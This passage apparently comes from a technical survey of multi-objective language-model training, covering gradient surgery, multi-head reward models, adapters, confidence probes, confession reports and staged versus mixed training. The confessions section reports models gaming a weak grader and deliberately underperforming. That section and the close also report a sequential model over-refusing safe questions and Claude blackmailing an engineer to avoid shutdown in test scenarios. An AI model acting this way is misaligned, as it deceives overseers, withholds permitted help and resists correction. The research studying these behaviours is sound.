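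Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the model's outputs were, which they measure as entropy. Maths training usually reduced entropy and chat training increased it. A model that started with maths therefore tried fewer different answers when it reached the chat stage, which may have left it less to learn from.

They then mixed maths and chat in every batch, in ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1. More maths data gave better maths scores, but even the model trained on 90% maths scored lower in maths than the one trained only on maths. Chat scores followed the proportions less closely. Compared with training in stages, mixing generally gave higher chat scores and lower maths scores.

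On Llama, the gradients for maths and chat often conflicted and differed in length. Modular gradient surgery (MGS) deals with this by applying PCGrad separately within each module, such as an attention or feed-forward layer.

Suppose a network has two modules. In the first, both objectives have the gradient $(3,0)$. In the second, they have the conflicting gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$. The inner product of the two objectives' gradients over the whole network is $9-2=7$, which is positive, so ordinary PCGrad changes nothing. MGS leaves the first module's update unchanged and replaces the second module's update of $(-1,1)$ with $(0.2,1.4)$.

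| Update | Gain on loss 1 | Gain on loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum or PCGrad | 17 | 21 |
| MGS | 18.2 | 19 |

In this case, MGS moves some of the progress from loss 2 to loss 1. It doesn't prevent any harm, because neither loss was getting worse under the plain sum. MGS has a clearer advantage over ordinary PCGrad when the full-network gradients conflict, because PCGrad then also changes modules where the objectives agree, while MGS leaves those modules alone.

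A weighted sum of the losses can't reproduce MGS because it has to use the same weights in every module. With two objectives, PCGrad is the same as multiplying each gradient by a factor of at least one, and MGS can apply different factors in each module. In the example, the factors are 1 and 1 in the first module and 3 and 1.4 in the second.

Averaged over the three subjects, MGS scored 4.5 points higher than ordinary mixed training on Qwen and 4.3 points higher on Llama. Cai and colleagues report these as relative gains of 11.1% and 16.6%, which implies that ordinary mixing averaged about 40.5 and 26. MGS also beat PCGrad applied to the whole network. Longer training raised maths performance by another 3% in relative terms.

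The overhead was negligible in their training system, which splits the model across processors. Separate prompts for each subject also help keep it low.

The main weakness is the narrow search for weights. Cai and colleagues tried only three ratios of maths to chat, whereas each translation front used nine proportions and six learning rates. Their loss also averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a subject with longer answers has more influence than its share of the prompts. A 1:1 mixture of prompts may therefore be far from equal weighting, and part of the gain could come from MGS correcting that imbalance. Testing a finer range of mixtures on all three subjects would show how much of the gain does.

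### When surgery is worth its cost

On most image and translation tasks, gradient surgery has not improved results enough to justify its extra computation. A developer with two objectives should first tune the weights, preferably on a smaller model from the same family, and use any spare computation for a larger model. Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine algorithms on language models is consistent with this advice, since interference depended more on the model than on how they combined the objectives.

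MGS has the strongest support so far. It produced gains of several points with almost no overhead, and it can make changes that global weights can't. It is worth trying when a model trains on different kinds of prompts and rewards in the same batch, as long as the developer also tunes the mixture. RACO is a reasonable option for very unequal weights, but its advantage over a well-tuned weighted sum is less certain. MGDA is worth at least one run when three or more objectives need a balanced result and weighted sums keep producing poor results on one of them.

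## Separate heads, adapters and outputs

Gradient surgery changes how objectives share the same parameters. A developer can instead separate the objectives, for example by giving each its own output layer in the reward model, adapter in the language model, or separately rewarded part of the response. How well this prevents interference depends on what the objectives still share.

### Several scores from one reward model

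Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each answer on 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A shared network turns the prompt and answer into a vector $h$. Each quality has its own head, a list of weights $w_i$ that gives the score $w_i\cdot h$. They trained the heads on ratings because a comparison treats a pair rated 1 and 5 the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. With $r_i$ as the rating for quality $i$, the loss on one answer is

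$$L=\sum_i (w_i\cdot h-r_i)^2.$$

The gradient for each head depends only on that head's own error. The gradient that flows back into the shared network is a sum over all the heads:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=2\sum_i (w_i\cdot h-r_i)\,w_i.$$

Suppose two heads have weights $(1,0)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$, and both scores are one point too low. With squared error, their gradients with respect to the shared representation $h$ are $(-2,0)$ and $(1.6,-1.2)$, which have a negative inner product. The gradients therefore conflict in the shared network, even though the heads share no weights. Moving $h$ against the sum of the gradients still raises both scores equally, so the conflict here only slows progress.

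ArmoRM trains its heads on a frozen shared network, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues took from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons. With the network's output $h$ fixed, the loss splits into 19 independent regressions, so adding a quality can't change the scores for the others. But the network can't learn new features for the new heads. For example, an honesty head can't tell an honest "I don't know" from an evasive one if $h$ doesn't distinguish them.

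A second small network, the gate, then combines the 19 scores into one. Its input is the prompt, and its outputs are non-negative weights that sum to one, so safety can count for more on a risky request than on a maths problem. Most of the scores rose with the length of the answer, and non-negative weights can't cancel a bias that the scores share. Before combining the scores, Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. They trained the gate on comparisons, with everything else frozen.

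This example reuses the helpfulness and safety scores for the three paracetamol replies from the example of multiplied rewards. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, the totals are 0.18 for the bare figure, 0.82 for the flat refusal and 0.88 for the reply that recommends a poisons line, which scores highest. If the gate classifies the prompt as a routine medical question and gives safety 0.2 and helpfulness 0.8, the totals are 0.72, 0.28 and 0.67, and the bare figure scores highest.

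ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer comparisons, while the reward model that supplied its shared network scored 83.6. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat comparisons, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did not report results for a version with fixed weights in place of the gate. The heads and gate were also trained on 18 datasets of ratings and comparisons, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

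### Two reward models, one language model

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a single model may struggle to score both well when they conflict. Both reward models started from chat model checkpoints, but they shared no parameters during later training.

Meta still trained each model on some of the other's data. After many trials, it trained the helpfulness model on all its own helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data, drawn from its safety comparisons and open-source sets. The safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues' reward models did worse than chance on one kind of data when trained only on the other, which suggests why some mixing is useful.

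A second reward model adds billions of parameters, whereas ArmoRM's 19 heads add about 78,000. The case for a second model is strongest when reward models are small, because large ones lose little accuracy when trained on both objectives. Separate models also avoid the problem of shared neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova found in small reward models trained on both.

None of this separates the objectives in the language model, which normally trains on one combined reward. If the gate gives quality $i$ the weight $g_i(x)$ on prompt $x$, the gradient of the expected reward on that prompt is

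$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y)\Big]=\sum_i g_i(x)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[r_i(x,y)\big].$$

This is a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, which can still conflict. The gate can change the weights between prompts, but all answers to the same prompt get the same weights. An answer that scores (0.45, 0.45) therefore ranks below at least one of (1, 0) and (0, 1), whatever weights the gate chooses. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes a typical use of ArmoRM, mixing pairs of its scores into one preference signal and then training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on that signal.

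Separate scores are still useful because the developer can normalize each one separately, as GDPO does, set a limit on one of them, or change how they are weighted without retraining the reward model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, also uses ArmoRM's 19 heads to look for conflicts between qualities. It treats the gated total separately because the gate changes that total's direction from prompt to prompt.

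### An adapter for each objective

Methods that separate objectives inside the language model usually use adapters. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes HoE, a system that builds adapters from existing models, each trained on one objective. HoE subtracts the original model's weights from each trained model's weights, then compresses the difference into a LoRA adapter. It also merges the trained models to make adapters for combinations of objectives, such as weighting every objective equally.

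If $W$ is a layer's original weight matrix and $B_jA_j$ is adapter $j$, the layer's output for input $x$ is

$$Wx+\sum_j a_j\,B_jA_j\,x.$$

The weights $a_j$ depend on the user's stated preferences and on small networks called routers. For preferences of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, HoE can combine an expert for (0.5, 0.5) with one for (0.7, 0.3) in equal parts. The routers take the hidden values in each block of the network as input, so the mixture can differ between layers and between tokens.

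Li, Du and colleagues freeze the adapters and train the routers by reinforcement learning, giving most weight to the objective furthest below a target. They report that a plain weighted sum often pushed the model towards one extreme or made training unstable.

Training each objective in its own model prevents gradient conflict between them, and a developer can add an objective later without retraining the rest. Training the single-objective models takes the most compute. In a test with three objectives, each model took 42 hours to train from scratch on four A100 processors, while each of the two routers took 3.2 hours. The finished system took about 23% longer to produce an answer than a single model.

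### When one request needs two objectives

The adapters act on the same hidden values, so they can interfere when the model uses them together. Take two consecutive layers, ignore the nonlinear steps between them, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the changes made by a helpfulness adapter and a harmlessness adapter. At equal weights the output is

$$\big(W_2+\tfrac12P_2+\tfrac12Q_2\big)\big(W_1+\tfrac12P_1+\tfrac12Q_1\big)x.$$

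Multiplying this out gives the terms $\tfrac14P_2Q_1x$ and $\tfrac14Q_2P_1x$, in which one adapter acts on the other's output. Neither term occurred when each objective was trained alone. The adapters' changes can also cancel each other. If one adapter moves a hidden vector by $(2,1)$ and the other by $(-2,1)$, their average is $(0,1)$, and the first component of both changes is lost.

Li, Du and colleagues tested HoE with Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Psoups, a dataset none of the models had trained on. The table gives reward-model scores. The last column is the average of HoE's scores on the two separate objectives, which is the score a model would get if it matched both specialists at once.

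| Objectives requested | Starting model | HoE | Average of separate HoE scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.15 | 3.05 | – |
| Harmlessness | 0.85 | 2.25 | – |
| Humour | −0.83 | 2.03 | – |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.91 | 1.02 | 2.65 |
| Harmlessness and humour | −0.07 | 1.79 | 2.14 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 0.10 | 1.78 | 2.54 |

The starting model's combined scores are all within 0.1 of the averages of its separate scores, so the combined scores are probably averages. If so, HoE kept most of its gains on requests that combined humour with another objective, but lost almost all of them on requests that combined helpfulness with harmlessness. Two competing methods, PAD and PARM, scored 1.25 and 1.21 on that combination. On HelpSteer2 prompts, HoE scored 0.66 for helpfulness and harmlessness together, just above the starting model's 0.63 and below all seven competing methods.

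Going from three adapters and one router to four adapters and three routers raised the Psoups score for humour and helpfulness from 1.53 to 1.91, but the score for helpfulness and harmlessness only from 0.97 to 1.05. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models may be part of the problem. Both were trained on HH-RLHF, where training on either objective's data moved the model away from the other objective. If the two reward models rank answers to ordinary prompts in opposite orders, no arrangement of adapters can score highly on both.

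Switching adapters within an answer can help when the objectives matter at different points. In one example, a user asks what to say to a friend whose heavy makeup makes her look like a clown. When helpfulness, harmlessness and humour have nearly equal weights, the helpfulness adapter dominates the opening words, "Maybe you could say something like". The harmlessness and humour adapters have more influence on the compliment that follows. But switching doesn't help when the objectives conflict over the same token, such as whether to state a number of tablets or begin a refusal.

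A router can also choose experts without taking the user's preferences as input. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, present AlignX, which has separate experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Its router takes the request as input, and the model combines the experts' outputs in a weighted sum. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) describes an earlier system, TrinityX, that uses the same kind of sum. A request that needs two objectives therefore gets a blend of two experts' hidden values, which may not correspond to a good answer.

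In an ablation on LLaMA-2-7B, adding the experts lowered the share of unsafe answers from 30.7% to 23.6% and raised the honesty score from 58.4% to 74.3%. Using only the highest-ranked expert worked nearly as well as blending two or three, which is not surprising because each of the three main test sets targets a single objective. Kashyap and colleagues also tested AlignX on HoneSet, a set of 930 questions on which honesty and helpfulness conflict, but they did not test a competing system on it. In their own results for the full systems on LLaMA-2-7B, TrinityX is well ahead of AlignX on helpfulness and honesty and only 0.7 points behind on safety, although they say that AlignX improves on TrinityX.

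These systems also depend on recognizing what a request needs. On four tasks, Li, Du and colleagues compared HoE with LoRAMoE, which trains its adapters and router together. LoRAMoE did well on summaries and maths but struggled to tell harmful requests from innocent ones that looked harmful. HoE did better with a router trained specifically for helpfulness and safety. Separate adapters therefore move this classification problem into the router without removing it, since mixed reward models face it too.

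### A head that measures confidence

Two objectives can be completely separated when the second is a measurement, such as predicting whether an answer is right. A developer can freeze the language model and train a small head to make this prediction from the model's hidden values. Training changes only the head, so the model writes the same answers as before, with the same accuracy. A reward for accuracy can't make the head overconfident unless the developer resumes training the model.

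In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) added an early confidence head, which predicts, before the model answers, the chance that it will answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the head's training target. They fine-tuned the whole network along with the head, so the training could also have changed the answers. They had tried asking the model to state a percentage instead, but early experiments showed no major gains on unfamiliar tasks.

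After training on trivia alone, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but its head was often underconfident on other tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, the AUC was only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Training on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA, raised it to 0.85. It also raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.75 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that neither version had trained on.

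Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether the head measured the model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. They trained heads on two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data, then compared them on questions that only one of the models could answer. Each head gave a higher average probability to the questions its own model could answer, but only by about six percentage points. The heads may therefore have learned mostly how difficult questions are in general.

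More recent studies compare stated confidence with linear probes, which are single-layer heads on a frozen model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model on 3,020 responses. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probability. Both had an AUC of about 0.76, so the probe was better calibrated but no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that both measures matter because a head that always outputs the model's average accuracy has no calibration error but is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

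The advantage of probes over stated confidence varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with three to nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Probes on the same questions had AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the gains on maths were modest, and probes were mostly better calibrated when they read the hidden values after the model had solved the problem. Probes also learn from labelled answers, which gives them an advantage over models that haven't been trained to state their confidence. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model, which was trained to do so, reached an error of 0.03 on HotpotQA without a probe.

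A user who sees only text doesn't benefit from a probe unless the developer displays its output. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) therefore trains the model to state the probe's value. This training cut Qwen3-14B's calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar question sets and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones. But it also changes the parameters that produce the answers, so accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Training the model further for any other objective can also change its hidden values, and the developer then has to test the probe again.

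### A separate reward for an honest report

A developer can also reward two parts of the output separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report on its own answer, called a confession. A system message prompts the model for the confession after it finishes the answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and constraints that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties.

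The usual mixture of rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and style applies to the answer. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. Let $y$ be the answer and $z$ the report, with advantages $A_y$ and $A_z$ calculated from their separate rewards. The basic update follows

$$A_y\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+A_z\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y).$$

The report's reward never multiplies the first term. If it did, training would favour answers that are easy to report on, whether or not they are good. The answer's reward never multiplies the second term, so training does not penalise the report for admitting a violation. DCPO separates the rewards for an answer and its stated confidence in the same way.

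Rewarding a model's work separately from its description of that work removes one conflict that a single reward would create. Suppose a model cheats on a coding test and then honestly describes what it did. If one reward covers the whole response, the model could lose the points it gained by cheating. With separate rewards, it can keep those points and also earn points for the honest description.

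The report's judge can still make mistakes, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to earn the report's reward. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. A false report might also fool its judge half the time, but the judge may accept an honest report 90% of the time if the model can point to the line of code that cheats.

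OpenAI tested this argument by training both parts against a weak judge. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number, such as "(12)", after sentences of a different length. As training went on, the judge became less accurate about the answers, but the reports became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly 100% of the violations.

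Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is apparently a share of all cases, not of violations, so if the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of its violations unreported. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model didn't detect. The method is therefore better suited to revealing deliberate shortcuts than unintentional errors, and it can't replace training for calibration.

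Barak and colleagues later compared the model's reports from before and after an improved version of the training. The reports changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the reports more often stated that the behaviour had broken an instruction. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to hide its abilities. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. That omission matters because the motive distinguishes deliberate underperformance from an ordinary mistake.

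The same parameters write the answer and the report, so separate rewards don't guarantee separate effects. An update that makes reports more honest can also improve or worsen the answers. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing parameters, because the model can write the report using hidden activations from writing the answer, which a separate monitor that reads only the text can't access. In many of their tests, though, a monitor did worse with the report than with the model's written reasoning. They suggest that the tests were a poor match, since many measured the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing.

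A report also comes too late to prevent harm. A model that gives the user with the headache a bare figure could honestly report that it should have recommended a poisons line, but the user would already have the figure. Developers might want to use such reports to improve the answers, for example by discarding any training response with a reported violation. That would join the two objectives again, because it would also discard the honest reports and leave the model to train mainly on responses with no reported violation.

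## Training in stages or mixing objectives in every batch

Developers can also train a model on one objective and then on another. How much the model retains from the first stage depends on the reference model, prompts and length of the second stage.

### When the order makes no difference

Train a model $\pi_0$ on reward $r_1$ with a drift penalty $\beta$. Leaving out the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one, the exact solution is

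$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r_1/\beta}.$$

Now train on $r_2$, with $\pi_1$ as the new reference model:

$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r_2/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}.$$

Training on $r_1$ and then $r_2$ gives the same model as training in the reverse order or jointly on $r_1+r_2$. If the stages use different penalties, the exponent becomes $r_1/\beta_1+r_2/\beta_2$, so a smaller penalty gives an objective more weight.

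If the developer resets the reference to $\pi_0$ for the second stage, the solution is

$$\pi_2\propto\pi_0\,e^{r_2/\beta},$$

and the first objective has disappeared. Starting the second stage from $\pi_1$ doesn't help, because the exact solution depends only on the reference and the reward.

In the paracetamol case, suppose the original model is equally likely to give the bare figure or a refusal. The helpfulness reward is 1 point higher for the figure than for the refusal, the harmlessness reward is 2 points lower, and $\beta=1$. Helpfulness training raises the figure's share from 50% to 73%. Harmlessness training with the helpfulness-trained model as the reference then lowers it to 27%, the same share as joint training gives. If the reference is reset to the original model before harmlessness training, the share falls to 12%.

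At 27%, the model is less helpful than before any training, although it has retained everything from the first stage. A lower score on the first objective therefore doesn't by itself show forgetting. A better test is whether the model does worse than one trained jointly on the same rewards.

This result assumes that the second stage covers every prompt, that training finds the exact solution, and that the network can represent it. In practice, the penalty measures drift only on the second stage's prompts. If none of them concerns medicine, the model's medical answers can change without raising the loss. Training can also stop early or take steps that are too large, and a small network may not be able to fit both objectives. Bhandari and colleagues' two-stage DPO runs came fairly close to the ideal, since adding the separate effects of the two stages predicted every final margin to within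 30%.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't fit the derivation because its loss has no reference model. A model that minimizes this loss reproduces the new data regardless of what it learned before. Reinforcement learning without a drift penalty has a similar problem, since its exact solution maximizes only the latest reward. The earlier objective still affects the model because training stops before reaching that solution. If each update multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, then $N_1$ updates on one reward and $N_2$ on the other give $\pi_0\,e^{\eta(N_1r_1+N_2r_2)}$, again in either order, so the number of updates on each reward acts as its weight.

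### Supervised fine-tuning after DPO

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning can fail to minimize the weighted loss $\lambda L_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{SFT}}$, however long the stages last. Their proof uses a simplified model with fixed features and gives both stages the same number of steps. For some datasets, the final loss stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible value for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

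For example, suppose the DPO data always prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, while the fine-tuning data contains both equally often. The reference model also produces both equally often, and $\beta=1$. DPO pushes the probability of $a$ towards 100%, and enough fine-tuning afterwards brings it back to 50%. Joint training with equal weights settles at 75%, where the weighted loss is 0.56, compared with 0.69 at 50%.

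The theorem shows only that such datasets exist, and it doesn't cover the more common order, in which DPO comes last. DPO penalizes drift from the model it starts with, but Fernando and colleagues argue that this penalty can't prevent forgetting when the two datasets differ.

ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT are joint training methods that compute one gradient at a time. At each step, ALRIGHT updates on DPO with probability $\lambda$ and on supervised fine-tuning otherwise. On average it follows the gradient of the weighted loss, and its gap from the lowest achievable weighted loss shrinks in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above its lowest achievable value, multiplies the DPO gap by $\lambda$ and the fine-tuning gap by $1-\lambda$, and updates on the objective with the larger result. It needs estimates of the lowest values, which come from separate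 training runs.

They tested these methods on Llama-3-8B, using HH-RLHF for DPO and answers written by GPT-4 for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those in the HH-RLHF test data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The three figures in each cell are for $\lambda=0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75, or for sequential runs in which DPO made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the training.

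| Training | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2, 65.6, 59.4 | 73.2, 72.8, 72.7 |
| Weighted sum | 81.9, 84.2, 88.4 | 73.5, 73.4, 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3, 85.8, 87.3 | 74.7, 72.7, 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6, 86.1, 83.8 | 72.4, 73.4, 74.2 |

All three joint methods beat sequential training by 19 to 31 points on win rate. The plain weighted sum did about as well as the new methods, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, so most of the gain comes from training jointly. The advantage of the new methods is speed, because they took little longer to run than sequential training, while the weighted sum took up to 58% longer. Fernando and colleagues report that their methods consistently beat the baselines on MMLU, but in the table each falls below sequential training at one setting.

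### Keeping the first objective in the second loss

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's stages but add a constraint that the reward from earlier stages must not fall too far. With a multiplier $\alpha$ on that constraint, the exact solution for the second stage is

$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{(\alpha r_1+r_2)/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{((1+\alpha)r_1+r_2)/\beta}.$$

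Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary sequential DPO. At $\alpha=0.1$, the paper's usual setting, the first objective gets a weight of 1.1. The extra weight builds up over further stages, so after three stages the weights are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.

The method, SPO, needs no separate reward model, because the change from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ already encodes the first reward. Let $t_w$ and $t_l$ be the amounts by which the first stage raised the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the changes since then. The second stage minimizes

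$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_w-s_l)-\alpha\beta(t_w-t_l)\big)\right].$$

Pairs on which the two objectives agree get more weight than pairs on which they disagree. At $\alpha=0.1$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.5 if the first stage favoured the now-rejected answer by 4 points of reward, and 0.60 if it favoured the preferred answer by 4 points.

Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. They made the task harder by adding harmless but unhelpful refusals to the data. The table gives scores from Safe RLHF's reward and cost models after the second stage.

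| $\alpha$ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| 0.05 | 6.53 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 6.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 7.13 | −1.42 |

The formula doesn't explain why raising the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 1.05 added 5.1 points, when raising it from 1.05 to 1.7 added only 0.6. Sequential DPO may have collapsed into refusing almost everything, and a small correction may have been enough to prevent this. In a related test with 200 safe questions, the sequential DPO model refused 62.5% after one pass over the harmlessness data and 46% after five, while the SPO model refused none.

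In a simpler experiment, Lou and colleagues separated forgetting from trade-offs by using four objectives that don't conflict. Each objective rewards the presence of its own special token, and one answer can contain all four tokens. After four stages of ordinary DPO, the token rewarded in the last stage appeared in 99.7% of answers, the token from the first stage appeared in 10.7%, and no answer contained all four. With SPO, 50.3% of answers contained all four.

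This failure can't be a trade-off between the objectives. The data for later stages probably contributed, because the other three tokens appeared only 10% of the time in both preferred and rejected answers. Training on those pairs therefore did little to reinforce the earlier tokens. Even with SPO, half the answers lacked at least one token, so the extra term only partly makes up for missing data.

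### Replaying old data

A developer can supply the missing data directly by mixing examples from earlier training into later stages. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning it added the loss from the original training on web text:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{web text}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right].$$

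A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on predicting ordinary text, which protects general abilities. Replaying refusals would protect harmlessness instead. Replay also makes the second stage partly joint training, because the old objective again contributes to the updates.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, tested replay on a small image classifier. They trained it to recognize clothing and then used GRPO to teach it to tell odd digits from even ones. Its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. Replaying clothing images kept it at 86.6%, while changing the optimizer or limiting how far the parameters moved kept it at 54% at best.

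Vision-language models forgot other skills when trained on single subjects with reinforcement learning. After GRPO on questions from medical textbooks, a two-billion-parameter model's score for counting objects fell by 67%. An average across tests can hide such a loss if other scores rise. With a penalty for drift on the training prompts, the score on one test still fell by 36%. This supports the coverage explanation, because the penalty didn't measure drift on other kinds of prompts. Text-only models forgot far less than vision-language models.

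Kumar and colleagues propose penalizing changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens. Across nine combinations of model size and subject, the largest loss on any test was 9.1%. But their theory shows that random text can't protect behaviour closely related to what the new training has to change. Protecting that behaviour requires relevant examples. Helpfulness and harmlessness often concern similar requests, so a developer would probably still need to replay real safety prompts.

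### Nemotron-Cascade: one domain at a time

Nvidia trains its Nemotron-Cascade models on human preferences, precise instruction following, maths, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order. Training in stages has practical advantages whether or not it causes forgetting. A rule can check a maths answer quickly, while testing code is slow, so in separate stages maths updates don't have to wait for code tests. Developers can also set the answer length and learning rate for each domain.

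Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nemotron-Cascade* that reinforcement learning resists forgetting partly because the model learns from its own answers, so useful old behaviour keeps appearing in the training data. They add that the rewards in different domains have much in common, since accurate, concise answers are better in all of them. To reduce interference further, they kept prompts from different domains apart and trained on general domains before specialized ones.

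The first reason holds only for behaviour that the current prompts bring out. During the programming stage, for example, a model practises writing code but not declining dangerous medical questions.

The table shows scores for the eight-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning. ArenaHard measures how well a model answers difficult user requests, and IFEval measures instruction following.

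| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software engineering (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Maths | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
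| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

Most losses were small. Preference training even raised the programming score by 10.5 points without any programming prompts, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to shorter and less repetitive answers. But it lowered the instruction-following score by 20.7 points. They explain that the preference-training prompts resembled those in IFEval, and that the reward model rewarded qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. Reinforcement learning can therefore undo earlier training when the prompts are similar and the rewards conflict, as is often the case for helpfulness and harmlessness.

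The next stage restored instruction following and lowered the ArenaHard score by only 2.1 points, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of staging. In early experiments, rewarding instruction following alone had made the answers worse by human standards. For models that always reason before answering, Wang and colleagues therefore added the preference score to the reward whenever an answer met all its instructions, which trained both objectives jointly within the stage. For the model in the table, they trained instruction following only in the mode without written reasoning.

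Wang and colleagues also report much worse results when they trained on instruction following before human preferences, although they give no figures. Ideally, the order of the stages would make no difference. Their loss had no drift penalty or other term to preserve earlier objectives.

### MiniMax-M2: several domains at once

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with about 230 billion parameters, of which it uses about 10 billion for each token. According to MiniMax, when training was sequential, gains in one domain eroded earlier gains in others. The company therefore mixes reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general requests throughout reinforcement learning. It still changes the mix in stages, starting with more reasoning and general requests and later increasing the share of agent and coding tasks.

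Both recipes move from general to specialized training. The main difference is that MiniMax keeps some general data in the later stages, which works like replay.

MiniMax gives no measurements for its claim about sequential training. Nvidia gives scores after every stage but doesn't compare them with a run that mixes the objectives. The two companies' models also differ in size, data and rewards, so comparing their final scores can't establish which method works better. A fair test would train the same starting model both ways, using the same prompts, rewards and total computation, with settings tuned separately for each method.

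Cai and colleagues came closer to this with their maths and chat runs, in which neither staging nor mixing was better on both. Like them, Wang and colleagues mostly measured abilities. Their preference data was partly meant to improve harmlessness, but none of the tests they ran after each stage measured it. If a model kept its maths score through the programming stage but became more willing to give dangerous advice, those tests would not detect the change.

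### Whether alignment survives later training

At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this question more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models in fictional scenarios where the models could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Further training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They report that improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that alignment kept improving.

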